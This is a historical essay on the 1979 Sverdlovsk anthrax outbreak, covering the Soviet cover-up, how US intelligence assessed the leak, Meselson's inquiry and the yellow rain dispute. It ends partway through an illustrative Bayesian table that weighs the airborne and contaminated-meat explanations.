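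The story could be true only if the animals fell ill before the people. Soviet officials later dated the livestock outbreak to late March. Some documents mention a sheep slaughtered in the village of Rudny on 28 March, but Meselson and colleagues found no documented diagnosis of anthrax in an animal before the losses in Abramovo on 5 April, a day after the first human case. Sheep owners in Abramovo also told the team that nobody in the village had caught the disease.

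Some local officials say they never believed the official explanation that contaminated meat caused the outbreak. Viktor Romanenko, who worked in the city's epidemiological service, told the New York Times that he and his colleagues knew it was "utter nonsense" because the timing and pattern of the cases pointed to a single airborne release. They still spent months seizing and testing meat. Romanenko was speaking some forty years later, when the cause was well known, and the doctors in *Epidemic of Mystery* remember being much less certain. But if he remembers his own views correctly, the cover-up did not depend on fooling the experts, since they went along with it anyway.

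For most of a year, only local people heard the story. Early in 1980 the Western press reported an anthrax accident, and the US embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and that year three Soviet journals, one medical, one veterinary and one legal, published supporting articles. Nikiforov and a co-author wrote the medical article, which attributed the human cases to contaminated meat and contact with sick animals. The legal journal described a woman who had dumped her dead cow in a well, and the veterinary journal named some of the affected villages.

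These articles must have looked convincing, because readers do not expect a state to invent a routine case against a careless cow owner. They were also risky, since the villages were real and anyone with a good enough map could find where they lay in relation to Compound 19.

### Seized records and signed promises

KGB agents meanwhile took medical records from the hospitals and from Romanenko's office. Raisa Smirnova, a ceramics worker who survived after a week unconscious, could go home only after signing a document that forbade her for 25 years to talk about what had happened. Pashkov, who then worked for the newspaper *Evening Sverdlovsk*, recalls that a New York Times correspondent rang the newsroom during the outbreak, and that the editor told everyone to stop answering long-distance calls. If he has the timing right, a foreign reporter had heard something months before the press abroad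 reported it.

In late 1991 Larisa Mishustina, a member of parliament from Sverdlovsk, wrote to President Boris Yeltsin in *A Deputy's Request* that the families had been paid only 50 roubles each. She added that he surely knew as well as she did that a leak at the military base had caused the deaths.

Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, which made the remark pointed. It is hard to establish what he knew at the time. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) quotes an interview in which he recalled an official finding that blamed a dog, and said that the KGB admitted the military's responsibility only later. According to Meselson's summary of Yeltsin's memoirs in Statecraft, Yeltsin asked Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, for the cause and never heard back. But The National Interest reports that the local party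 boss was "apparently told" of a leak and ordered the washing. Yeltsin had an obvious reason to play down what he knew. Still, the army hid its weapons work from people much more senior than a regional party secretary, so he may well have had strong suspicions and no official answer.

A good deal of evidence escaped seizure. Nobody asked Ilyenko for her own notes, which she kept at home. Her entry for 20 April reads: "358 got sick. 45 died. 214 in Hospital 40." *Epidemic of Mystery* treats the 45 as deaths at her hospital alone, which would imply a much higher total than 66. But the case table in *Science* also lists exactly 45 dated deaths across the whole city up to that day. So she more likely recorded the city's total, and her note is good evidence that the later table is nearly complete. The 358 probably includes many people with a fever whom doctors were only screening for anthrax.

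The most important evidence the security service missed was in the pathology department. Abramova, Grinberg and their colleagues had autopsied 42 of the victims. Connor (1993), in *How the Russians poisoned their own*, describes how the security service removed the autopsy reports, while the two pathologists kept tissue samples set in paraffin wax and notes on the appearance of each victim's organs. Years later this material showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

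Grinberg's own account of keeping the samples is more modest than some others, which make it sound like a daring concealment. He told Connor that he and Abramova regarded the samples as their intellectual property and showed them to nobody, and that the security service never contacted him about them. In a letter to their American colleagues in about 1992, Abramova and Grinberg still insisted that practically all the slides were their own work. They took a risk by keeping the material and saying nothing, but they were also behaving as pathologists normally do with an extraordinary set of cases.

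The KGB understandably overlooked the wax blocks, since examining them took a microscope and training, whereas any officer could read the cause of death in an autopsy report. David Walker, an American pathologist who later examined the samples, suspected that the Russian authorities let foreign scientists in because they thought there was nothing left to find.

### Why the Aral outbreak stayed hidden longer

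The Soviet state had concealed an earlier accident far more successfully. In the summer of 1971, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. The first patient was a fisheries biologist who had been on a research ship near the army's test island. She brought the disease home, and three people died. (Zilinskas, in 2016, dates the outbreak to 1972 and counts five deaths.) The authorities vaccinated about 50,000 people in less than two weeks and stopped all traffic into and out of town.

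Even so, the outside world heard nothing about the outbreak for thirty years. The Soviet Union never officially reported it abroad, and even the internal medical report gave a natural cause, according to Relias Media's *Fear of airborne smallpox is behind push to vaccinate*. Burgasov, the official who had blamed meat for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, made the first public admission. He told the *Moscow News* in late 2001 that a smallpox test had killed civilians after a research boat came within 15 kilometres of the island, RFE/RL reported. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002) then published a translation of the Soviet medical report in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, with an analysis by the American researcher Alan Zelicoff, who blamed a weapons test.

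The smallpox deaths are less firmly linked to the test than the anthrax is to Compound 19. Associated Press' *Research suggests smallpox killed three in Russia* reported that some scientists were openly sceptical of Zelicoff's analysis, and the ship had called at other ports where the biologist might have caught the disease. Burgasov was in a position to know and gained nothing obvious by confessing, but he had spent years defending a false account of Sverdlovsk.

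If a test caused the Aralsk outbreak, the town's distance from the island helped to hide it. Many people in southern Sverdlovsk guessed the source at once because they lived beside a closed military base. In Aralsk, people caught smallpox from each other, and only someone who knew the ship's route and the date of a secret test could have connected the two. A single traveller can also start a smallpox outbreak naturally, so a few cases in a port needed no special explanation. Far fewer people died in Aralsk than in Sverdlovsk, so there were fewer families and doctors who might one day talk to a foreigner.

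Foreign governments also had less reason to investigate Aralsk, because in 1971 there was no treaty for the Soviet Union to violate. By 1980 a treaty existed, and American questions about Sverdlovsk pushed Soviet officials into publishing village names, case descriptions and dates that outsiders could check. Nobody asked about Aralsk, so Moscow never had to publish any account of it, true or false. The medical report stayed in the files until the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, obtained it in early 2002 through its office in Almaty. Kazakhstan had by then been independent for ten years, and Moscow no longer controlled access to the report.

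## Reading the first signs: rumours, satellite images and intelligence estimates

American intelligence agencies first heard of the Sverdlovsk outbreak through rumours, which took months to reach them in a usable form. In *What Did Happen at Sverdlovsk?*, the Washington Post columnists Evans and Novak (1980) described a leaked intelligence report to President Carter, which said that people on the streets of Moscow were talking of a "disaster" in Sverdlovsk by late May 1979. The earliest American document in the declassified collection edited by Wampler and Blanton dates from 15 October, more than six months after the anthrax release. Its title mentions "additional rumors", so the CIA had already heard others.

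### Forty to sixty deaths

The CIA's source in October was a Soviet émigré who described an accident at a biological warfare institute in Sverdlovsk in May 1979 and 40 to 60 deaths. Analysts already suspected the site was used for weapons work and thought the disease might be anthrax, but they treated a weapons accident as only one possible explanation. According to Wampler and Blanton, they did not have enough evidence to blame the deaths on illegal storage of a biological weapons agent.

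They doubted that the Soviets would work with an agent for which they had no effective antidote or vaccine. The Soviet Union had both, but nobody had told the hospitals which disease they were treating.

Two weeks later the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, gave much the same account. It added that the army had reportedly quarantined the city in mid-May. Its analysts also found no conclusive evidence of a weapons accident, and repeated this on 9 November.

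Press reports were even less helpful. Wampler and Blanton trace the first one to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, which in October reported a germ accident with thousands of deaths but gave no details. According to *Chemical Warfare* (1980), an article in the British *State Research Bulletin*, the weekly magazine *Now!* published a version on 26 October. It cited an unnamed traveller and put the accident in Novosibirsk rather than Sverdlovsk. The West German tabloid *Bild* reprinted this version the next day.

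An analyst who collected all these reports would have been right to be cautious, because they gave two different cities, probably the wrong month, and a death toll of anything from 40 to several thousand.

The same article mentions that a Sverdlovsk newspaper had already referred to anthrax in April 1979, though not to any accident. This was a better clue, and together with the émigré's story it would have pointed to the right disease and month. It is unclear whether any American analyst saw the newspaper at the time.

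### Looking again at the spring of 1979

The CIA's view had started to change by 16 January 1980, when its analysts wrote that recent intelligence strengthened the case for a weapons accident. They still regarded its size and the agent involved as guesswork. The new information included visits to Sverdlovsk by the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and the health minister, Boris Petrovsky. A second report on 28 January added claims that an explosion had caused the deaths and that the authorities had barred civilian doctors from treating the victims.

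The newspapers also published more details in early 1980. The Frankfurt paper described an explosion in April 1979 at a secret military installation near Sverdlovsk, a cloud of anthrax and about a thousand deaths. *Bild* published its own account in February.

As these stories came out, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of Ustinov's visit. Wampler and Blanton, who rely here mainly on the 2001 book *Germs* by three New York Times reporters, call these signs "possibly corroborative".

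The agencies had therefore held some of the evidence for most of a year without understanding it. This is not very surprising, because trucks and guards are normal around a military base in a closed city, and the analysts had thousands of other Soviet sites to watch. They learned from the rumours which city, base and approximate weeks to examine.

But evidence found this way is weaker than it looks, because someone who searches old photographs for signs of an accident will probably find something that fits. The significance of the roadblocks depends on how often they appeared around Soviet bases in an ordinary month. The roadblocks also fit the Soviet explanation, since some may have been the checkpoints where officials seized uninspected meat.

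The trucks and Ustinov's visit are harder to explain by bad meat. Evans and Novak asked why a leading member of the Politburo would concern himself with a rare disease in a distant provincial city. The question was fair, though a defence minister might have visited after any serious accident at an army base.

The Defense Intelligence Agency probably made the most valuable addition on 3 March 1980, when it reported that many of the victims had worked at a ceramics factory next to the base. Knowing where victims had been can help distinguish an airborne release from food poisoning. In a report of 4 April, quoted in The Washington Post's *Soviet Breaches of Treaty Promises* (1980), the CIA placed the factory downwind of the base. The CIA concluded that the victims had died of pulmonary (inhalation) anthrax and that bad beef was therefore an unlikely cause.

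### From "insufficient" to "compelling"

In mid-March the agencies issued a joint assessment, the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. They blamed an accident at the military facility and rejected other explanations, including a badly run program to test or produce vaccines. All the agencies except the State Department concluded that there was a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active biological warfare program at the site. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the facility was currently producing weapons.

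In an undated memorandum from about the same time, CIA analysts called the evidence of a weapons accident circumstantial but "compelling". In support, they said that the Soviets had used military forces almost exclusively to deal with the outbreak and had concealed the exact nature of the disease. The first claim was wrong, since civilian doctors and a regional commission handled most of the response. The second was at best half true, because posters in Sverdlovsk named anthrax. The joint assessment also treated official silence as suspicious, which was more reasonable because Moscow had told other countries nothing.

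These facts did not fully justify the word "compelling". The evidence from the ceramics workers and the form of the disease was stronger.

It is also hard to tell how many separate sources the analysts had. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee described its information as consistent and technically accurate, but censors have removed the words identifying its sources. Consistency between reports is weak evidence if several people are repeating one story. On 21 March the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated translations of two *Bild* articles and treated details in them as support for the anthrax theory. If *Bild* got its information from the same circle of émigrés as the intelligence agencies, the analysts were counting one rumour twice.

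Some critics suspected that the publicity was politically motivated. The Soviet army had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and relations with Washington were at their worst for years. *Chemical Warfare* cites a Daily Telegraph report that officials in Washington admitted the publicity was part of an effort to stir up public opinion about Soviet weapons. The article hints that the CIA might have planted the story in the press, but offers no evidence. The classified reports make that less likely, because they show that CIA analysts took the rumours seriously in private months before the government went public. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reports that a State Department spokesman announced "disturbing indications" of a treaty violation in March 1980. Politics may well have affected the timing of that announcement, but it is a weaker explanation for the change in the estimate.

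The agencies later became less sure that there was an active program at Sverdlovsk. A US Army paper of October 1981 reported that the committee's working group on biological and chemical weapons saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had some anthrax for use in weapons, but now thought an active program at Sverdlovsk only "possible". This was close to the State Department's original dissent. Production had in fact moved to Stepnogorsk after the accident.

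Reports from people with contacts in the city did little to settle the matter. In July 1980 two dentists said that friends who were doctors in Sverdlovsk had told them about deaths from some "biochemical" weapon. That October an observer inside the city reported a local story that a gas explosion had killed 100 people. A 1982 account described an explosion at a chemical factory.

### Right about the cloud, wrong about the numbers

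The agencies got the main facts right. People had inhaled anthrax that escaped from the military laboratory in April 1979, and Meselson and colleagues reached the same conclusion fifteen years later with much better evidence. When President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet government had hidden the truth, American analysts saw this as final vindication, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The newspaper also recalled that some allies and independent experts had criticised the original claim as resting on thin evidence. That criticism was fair, because the government could show little evidence for the claim in 1980.

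The estimates of the death toll became less accurate as the agencies grew more confident. The émigré's figure of 40 to 60, which the CIA heard in October 1979, was close to the 66 deaths that researchers later documented. By November 1980 analysts put the toll at 200 to 1,000, according to The Washington Post. A US Air Force summary from that autumn included unofficial estimates of up to 2,000.

The Pentagon made its case publicly in a Defense Intelligence Agency booklet, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986). The booklet repeated reports that hundreds of people had died within seven to ten days and that there might have been 1,000 or more cases in the following weeks. The later case table lists only 45 dated deaths up to 20 April, more than two weeks into the outbreak.

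Some of the exaggeration may have come from counting patients as deaths. Margarita Ilyenko's private note for 20 April listed 358 people as sick, and someone who heard about crowded wards could easily have assumed that hundreds had died. The émigré press also had no way to check the figures it printed.

The inflated death toll mattered because American analysts used it to link the outbreak to a treaty violation. They reasoned that so many deaths required a very large release, and that such a quantity could not have been meant for peaceful or defensive research. According to Evans and Novak, the report to Carter made this argument directly. Experts still disagree about how much escaped, but the death toll the analysts used was several times too high.

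Even without the high figures, 66 anthrax deaths in one city in about six weeks would have been enough to show the agencies that the outbreak was extraordinary. The Defense Intelligence Agency calculated from Soviet statistics that about 700 people in the whole country would catch anthrax in a normal year. Most would catch it through the skin, with only about 17 intestinal cases and eight inhalation cases.

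No one has shown that there was an explosion, either. The émigré press and the CIA's report of 28 January 1980 mentioned one, and in 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency still thought that a pressurised system had "probably exploded". The Washington Post reported that residents had heard a loud explosion, but dated it to late April, about three weeks after the release. Later accounts from Russian insiders describe a missing filter or a faulty exhaust system. The story that the base commander killed himself is also unproven. Evans and Novak presented it as a fact that undermined the Soviet explanation, while The Washington Post called it unconfirmed.

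### Why the analysts needed a second wave

Under the American theory, inhaled spores caused the first deaths and meat from contaminated cattle caused the later ones, which would make the Soviet explanation partly true.

The reason was that analysts believed people had gone on dying for nearly two months, and they assumed that inhalation anthrax appears within days of exposure. On that assumption, a cloud that passed over the city on one day in early April could explain the deaths in the first two weeks but not those in May, so the later victims must have been infected in some other way. If cattle had eaten spores that fell on the pastures, people who bought the meat could have fallen ill weeks later.

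This was a reasonable explanation given what the analysts believed, but they were wrong to think that people could not fall ill weeks after inhaling anthrax spores. Wampler and Blanton write that investigators later rediscovered studies from the 1950s which indicated that this could happen, so one release was enough to explain both the early and the late deaths. The analysts seem either not to have known about these studies or not to have seen that they applied.

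The agencies had also been told that the outbreak lasted longer than it did. Their reports put its end in late May, early June or mid-summer, but the last known victim died on 16 May. Vaccinations, inspections and cleaning probably continued after people stopped falling ill, and an outsider who heard about them could easily conclude that the disease was still spreading.

The second wave weakened the American case. If contaminated meat had killed the later victims, some patients should have had intestinal anthrax, but the American sources had not described any. Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, took this as a reason to doubt the sources altogether.

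Some officials looked for another explanation for the timing. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a secret memorandum to the CIA's deputy director, suggested that vehicles had stirred settled spores back into the air. He thought this could explain why the outbreak lasted six weeks and why many of the victims were drivers. But he still found it "at best surprising" that the Soviets had taken so long to contain the outbreak. The delay would not have been surprising if infected people had simply fallen ill at different times.

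Russian officials used the same mistaken assumption to defend the army. In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton quote, General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the defence ministry argued that after a single military release, "two or three days and everyone would be finished". He treated the length of the outbreak as evidence that the base was not responsible. American analysts had also noticed that the outbreak lasted longer than they expected from a single release, and had added a second source of infection to explain it.

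### Why the agencies missed Biopreparat

American accusations in the 1980s understated the Soviet threat, as Wampler and Blanton point out, although critics at the time accused Washington of exaggerating it. Of their summaries of 32 declassified documents, only the last, of a document from September 1992, mentions Biopreparat. That collection is about Sverdlovsk, so one would not expect much on other sites. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's booklet covered the whole Soviet effort, and its chapter on the Soviet biological warfare organisation did not mention Biopreparat either.

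That chapter was mostly about the Chemical Troops, a branch of the army with about 45,000 soldiers in the ground forces, thousands of special vehicles and its own academies. The booklet wrongly described them as overseeing the development of biological weapons, which was the Fifteenth Directorate's job. The Chemical Troops were much easier to see because their main job was to help ordinary units survive on a contaminated battlefield, so they trained and drove in the open.

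The Sverdlovsk accident also drew attention to the older, military half of the program. American analysts had suspected Compound 19 long before the leak, so the outbreak mainly confirmed their suspicion about one site. It could not have led them to the institutes at Obolensk or Koltsovo, which had nothing to do with the leak.

Satellites could have shown Western analysts the buildings at Soviet weapons plants. Satellites and signal interception are examples of "national technical means", the arms control term for the ways one state observes another without its consent. These methods had worked well for counting missile silos, which have a distinctive shape and no civilian use. But a fermentation plant looks the same from above whether it makes animal feed or anthrax. At most, an image can show a fence, a railway line or an unusually large building, and many ordinary Soviet factories had those.

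The country also had a very large number of legitimate plants of this type, so reserve weapons plants like Berdsk and Omutninsk were just a few sites in a big industry. The Defense Intelligence Agency described a Soviet industry that grew microbes as protein for livestock feed, which was the largest in the world and produced more than a million tons a year. Other factories made vitamins, antibiotics and vaccines.

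American analysts had noticed the growth of this industry. The 1980 intelligence report to Carter stated that the Soviets had built large fermentation facilities, which would be useful "should Moscow decide to pursue production of biological weapons". Evans and Novak do not name the facilities, so it is unclear whether any belonged to Biopreparat. But the wording shows that the analysts saw such plants as a capability Moscow might use one day, and had no evidence that it had already decided to do so.

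Six years later the Defense Intelligence Agency came closer. It dated the Soviet decision to make biotechnology a top priority to 1974, the year the government founded Biopreparat. It wrote that the defence ministry was using the new technology, and the expertise of microbiological research institutes, to develop weapons. But it missed that the state had created a whole civilian organisation largely for this purpose. It attributed the large-scale production sites it had identified to the defence ministry, so those sites would not have included a plant under a civilian agency.

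In the booklet's foreword, the agency's director, Leonard Perroots, conceded that research for peaceful purposes is "virtually indistinguishable" from research for military purposes. Fred Mulley had described much the same difficulty in 1969.

The agencies also seem to have put limited effort into the subject. The committee that assessed the Sverdlovsk outbreak covered weapons and space systems in general, and biological weapons shared a working group with chemical ones. A major CIA-led estimate of February 1982 dealt mainly with the charge that Soviet allies were using "yellow rain" toxins in Southeast Asia, and assessed the Soviet Union's own chemical and biological program more briefly. The yellow rain charge later proved unsubstantiated, so some of the agencies' limited attention went to a violation that probably never happened while a much larger one continued.

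This evidence is indirect, because committee names and report contents do not show how many people worked on a problem. But low priority would fit the American view that biological weapons had little military use, since a government that thinks a weapon useless has less reason to look for it in other countries.

More analysts might not have been enough to interpret the satellite images. The agencies understood their photographs of Sverdlovsk only after an émigré and a few newspapers reported rumours that showed them what to look for. People outside the program had started those rumours because their relatives and colleagues were dying. Nobody gave the agencies comparable guidance on Biopreparat's plants until Pasechnik defected in 1989.

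## Testing the official explanation from a distance

No foreign investigator could work in Sverdlovsk before 1992, so for twelve years people outside the Soviet Union had to judge the contaminated-meat story from émigré reports, satellite images and what Soviet officials chose to tell them. Moscow gave only an outline of the outbreak in 1980 and then stopped answering questions. It gave a detailed account in private talks in 1986 and in public lectures in 1988.

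### The Soviet case in 1988

Three Soviet physicians spoke to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 10 to 17 April 1988. Pyotr Burgasov and Vladimir Nikiforov had led the medical response in 1979, and V. P. Sergiev had helped trace the cases. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who arranged the visit, set out their account in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988).

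Soviet officials traced the outbreak to animal feed. In their account, fodder was short in the winter of 1979, so the authorities let private livestock owners buy bone meal, a supplement made from slaughterhouse waste. On 25 March a plant at Aramil, 15 kilometres from Sverdlovsk, put a 29-ton lot on sale. Its workers had kept no record of sterilising times and had moved raw and treated material in the same wheelbarrows. The first animal fell ill on 29 March, and anthrax then appeared among livestock in at least eight villages. Owners slaughtered sick animals without calling a vet and sold the meat privately.

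According to the physicians, 96 people caught anthrax. Seventeen had the skin form and all survived. The other 79 had the gastrointestinal form, and 64 of them died. Almost a third of the 79 worked at the ceramics factory, which had received cattle carcasses on 8 April and sold the meat.

Nikiforov also showed colour autopsy photographs of bleeding lesions in the intestines. Some victims had hundreds of them. The photographs seemed to be the best evidence in the presentation, but the audience saw only the ones he had brought. Meselson's summary describes damaged lymph nodes around the gut and mentions the lungs, but not the lymph nodes of the chest.

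That July the US embassy in Moscow asked for more information. In August a Soviet diplomat handed over a 21-page epidemiological paper by Burgasov, Nikiforov and a colleague, according to an embassy cable.

### What the story explained

Much of the account matched what was known about anthrax. The disease was native to the region, where a Soviet publication had recorded 35 livestock outbreaks between 1956 and 1968. Contaminated bone meal had caused outbreaks elsewhere, including one in 1952 that infected hundreds of pigs in Ohio and neighbouring states. Bad meat, probably sausage, had also caused an outbreak of intestinal anthrax in Yaroslavl in 1927 that killed all 27 people who fell ill. The Los Angeles Times later wrote that the Soviet explanation had at least "the ring of truth".

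The physicians were also right on some points where American officials were wrong. Their figure of 64 deaths was much closer to the truth than the Pentagon's estimate of hundreds. They correctly denied that army doctors had taken over Hospital No. 40, which civilians had run. They were less honest in denying that any military personnel had caught anthrax, because the man whose autopsy first revealed the disease had just done reserve duty at the base next to Compound 19. Their audiences could not check any of these claims.

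Some people were reassured by the account of Donald Ellis, an American physicist from Northwestern University who worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979, accompanied by his family, and noticed nothing unusual. His experience made the wilder rumours, such as those of a thousand deaths, less likely. But it could not show whether the anthrax came from contaminated meat or a cloud of spores. Both sides agreed that dozens of people had died of anthrax that spring, so Ellis had missed an outbreak whichever explanation was true.

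### What it explained badly

On 13 April, while the physicians were still touring, David Einsel of the National Intelligence Council wrote his memorandum to the CIA's deputy director. He conceded that the story was plausible to people without access to intelligence, but thought the pattern of victims didn't fit it. About two thirds of them were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. He thought this looked more like a workplace accident than the result of black-market meat. The story had also changed since 1979 and 1980, when Soviet officials had admitted to few deaths or none.

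A rough calculation supports his point about households. The Soviet physicians thought hundreds or even a few thousand people had eaten infected meat. If 2,000 people ate it in families of four and 79 fell ill at random, four or five families should have had more than one case. If fewer people ate it, each person's risk was higher, and more families should have had multiple cases.

The physicians answered that families saved scarce meat for the adult who did the heaviest work, and that children ate their main meals at school, where the kitchens used inspected meat. On 12 May 1988 the CIA produced a top-secret critique subtitled *The Deception Continues*, which Wampler and Blanton summarise from a heavily censored copy. The CIA called the Soviet account a "fabrication" and singled out its explanation for the high number of men among the victims. The physicians had claimed that the male head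 of the household always got the largest portion of meat, and that heavy drinking had left many men with ulcers or gastritis, which made them easier to infect.

The physicians' explanation was possible, but it required separate assumptions about family meals, school kitchens and men's stomachs, all of which had to hold in dozens of homes at once. The airborne explanation had a similar weakness, which Einsel did not discuss. A cloud of spores over a city should infect some children, but the Soviet physicians reported only one sick child, a six-year-old girl who survived.

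The military's role was harder to use as evidence. The Defense Intelligence Agency claimed that soldiers had taken control of the response and that aircraft had sprayed disinfectant on roofs, but the Soviet physicians denied both. When asked what the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk was for, Burgasov told his questioner to ask the Defence Ministry. By then, the Soviet government had declared the site under the Biological Weapons Convention's information exchange and claimed that it held no pathogens.

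Soviet diplomats may not have known much more. In his interview with Statecraft, Meselson recalls that the foreign ministry could not get the laboratory's coordinates from the defence ministry, so a Soviet diplomat in Geneva asked him for them, and he supplied them. A spokesman this badly informed could sincerely repeat a false story, so his sincerity was weak evidence that the story was true.

The refusal to let foreigners investigate was only mildly suspicious. For years the Soviet Union had not published even ordinary health statistics, and it would probably have kept foreigners away from a military laboratory whether or not the laboratory had leaked.

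### Meselson's judgement

Meselson had worked on biological weapons control since 1963. Early in 1980 Julian Hoptman, who ran a small CIA unit on biological threats, brought him to the agency's headquarters as a consultant. One of the agency's sources was a doctor who had been in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and had since emigrated to Israel. The doctor believed that the patients had inhaled anthrax, but he had not treated any of them.

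In April 1980 Meselson told a House of Representatives hearing that neither explanation made sense to him. *Corrections and comments on text from Bill Broad* (2001), his letter to a New York Times reporter, reprints the testimony. Like the CIA's analysts, he could not see how a cloud that dispersed "quickly, like smoke" could keep causing new cases for a month. But he could not accept infected meat either if many people really had the lung form of the disease, and he wanted to know how reliable the diagnoses were. In a letter from about the same time he wrote that, based on what he knew, nobody had made the case for a treaty violation, and he pointed out that the Soviet Union also grew large amounts of anthrax to make vaccines.

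He did find that four of the villages named in the Soviet veterinary journal lay in a straight line, which favoured a cloud. He thought a highway might explain the alignment. The World Meteorological Organization in Geneva held wind records that could have suggested another reason, but he seems to have obtained them only for his later fieldwork.

Meselson decided that someone had to go to Sverdlovsk. In 1983 a Soviet official seemed willing to let him, and John McMahon of the CIA gave him a map so that his hosts could not pass off another building as the laboratory. Then Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, and the official wrote that it was not a good time. Later a health ministry official replied that he had gone to Sverdlovsk himself to save Meselson the trouble, and that there was nothing there. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Correspondence* lists further requests in 1986 and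 1988, and the offer of help in January 1992 that finally led to a visit.

In August 1986 the Soviet health ministry invited Meselson to Moscow instead and paid for the trip, according to a memorandum, *Discussion with Dr. Matthew Messelsen, Harvard University* (1986). He spent several days with Burgasov, Nikiforov and two colleagues, and briefed the US embassy before he left. In September he told officials in Washington that the Soviet story "seemed to hang together" but that he wanted to find out whether it was true. The State Department commented that he had not pressed the "tough questions".

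Other eminent scientists were more easily convinced. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, visited Moscow that October with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. In his memorandum *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance* (1986), he called the Soviet account "very likely to be true" and dismissed most of the émigré testimony as hearsay. But he also warned that an innocent outbreak would not remove concern about secret Soviet weapons work. He wanted Washington to keep asking about the suspect laboratories and to stop using the epidemic as evidence. Although he was wrong about the epidemic, its cause and the existence of a weapons program were separate questions, as he recognized. If a government rests its whole accusation on one disputed event, it can lose the argument about the program by losing the argument about the event.

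In his 1988 article, Meselson called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. He asked the US government to review its position and Moscow to open the military laboratory to foreign scientists. In May 1989 he went further, telling the Senate that "the burden of the evidence available" pointed to a failure to keep infected animals off the meat market, and that the next step was to visit the laboratory. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, no nation had a stockpile of biological weapons. That was probably untrue, since the Soviet defence ministry had obtained more time to destroy its stockpile.

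### Did he lend the story credibility?

Critics later accused Meselson of helping Moscow. Wampler and Blanton cite *Plague Wars*, a 1999 book by the journalists Tom Mangold and Jeff Goldberg, as critical of his scholarly support for the Soviet explanation. In a text he sent Meselson for comment in 2001, William Broad wrote that Meselson had "defended Moscow" for much of the decade, and that his credentials had put sceptical scientists and intelligence analysts at a disadvantage.

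Meselson replied that he had called the story plausible, never proven, and had always said that only independent experts on site could settle it. He complained that Broad, in quoting his Senate testimony, had left out the word "available" and the request for a visit. In 1988 he had also invited leading American specialists to criticise the Soviet physicians from the stage, and CIA and Pentagon staff to attend. When he obtained evidence that the victims had inhaled spores, he published it in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (1993), a year and a half before his team's full study.

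The record supports most of this reply. Meselson spent nine years asking to inspect the scene, which he is unlikely to have done if he were protecting a false story. But "the burden of the evidence available" is still a judgement about which side had the stronger evidence, even with the qualifier. Parts of the 1988 article also read as though Meselson were vouching for the Soviet claims. While summarizing the physicians' account, he wrote that there was "no evidence of inhalatory anthrax" without attributing the statement to them. He told Statecraft that he should have made it clearer that he was reporting their view and did not necessarily share it.

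He and Lederberg also gave too much weight to plausibility. Soviet officials knew the dates, the deaths and the layout of the city, so they could make even a false story plausible by fitting it to everything foreigners were likely to know. Meselson made much the same point to the New York Times in 2021, in a report reprinted by the NZ Herald, saying that careful design can make even "a completely crazy story" plausible.

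Scientists and intelligence officers also applied different standards of proof. A scientist can leave a question open until better evidence arrives, but an intelligence officer has to tell a government what is most likely now, because the government may need to act before anyone can visit the site. Meselson's demand for fieldwork was scientifically correct, but it left officials without an answer as long as the Soviet government refused to allow it.

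### How "yellow rain" damaged the anthrax case

The Reagan administration usually presented Sverdlovsk together with the "yellow rain" charge from Southeast Asia, for which the evidence was much weaker. According to Meselson's 2001 letter, a private contractor had reported finding fungal toxins, but the US Army's laboratory found none in more than 200 samples and Britain's Porton Down laboratory found none in about 50. The contractor had also reported toxins in control samples, which should have contained none.

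Thomas Seeley, a bee expert at Yale, suggested that the yellow material was honeybee droppings. Pollen analysis at the Smithsonian Institution supported him. Seeley and Meselson then went to Thailand with a local bee expert and found that showers of bee droppings were common there and that people seldom recognised them.

Meselson first doubted the anthrax accusation before the Reagan administration made the yellow rain charge, so that charge did not cause his initial doubts. But it gave him and other scientists a good reason to distrust the agencies making both accusations. By 1988 the editors of the journal that published his article were calling the evidence for both charges "largely discredited".

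Some of this distrust was reasonable. Most of the anthrax evidence was secret, so outsiders had to rely on the agencies' assurances, which deserved less weight after their serious mistake about yellow rain. But that mistake did not make infected meat a more likely cause, and it had no bearing on facts that came from the Soviet physicians themselves, such as the cluster of cases at the ceramics factory. The editors seem to have believed the Soviet explanation because they distrusted the agencies.

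### A worked example of weighing the evidence

Numbers can make it easier to see how much each piece of evidence mattered. The numbers here are illustrative guesses that nobody in the dispute used. To apply Bayes' rule in its odds form, an analyst starts with the odds of an airborne release against infected meat, then estimates how probable each new fact would be under each explanation. The analyst divides the fact's probability under an airborne release by its probability under infected meat, and multiplies the odds by this ratio to update them. A fact with a ratio of 1 favours neither explanation.

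Suppose the analyst starts with odds of 1 to 4 (0.25 to 1) in favor of a release, because infected animals are a much more common source of anthrax than laboratory accidents.

| Fact | Probability if airborne | Probability if meat | Ratio | Odds of airborne to meat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly adult men, one case per household | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Livestock near the city also had anthrax | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 0.25 to 1 |
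| Large cluster at a factory beside the base | 60% | 15% | 4 | 1 to 1 |
| No access for foreign investigators | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 |

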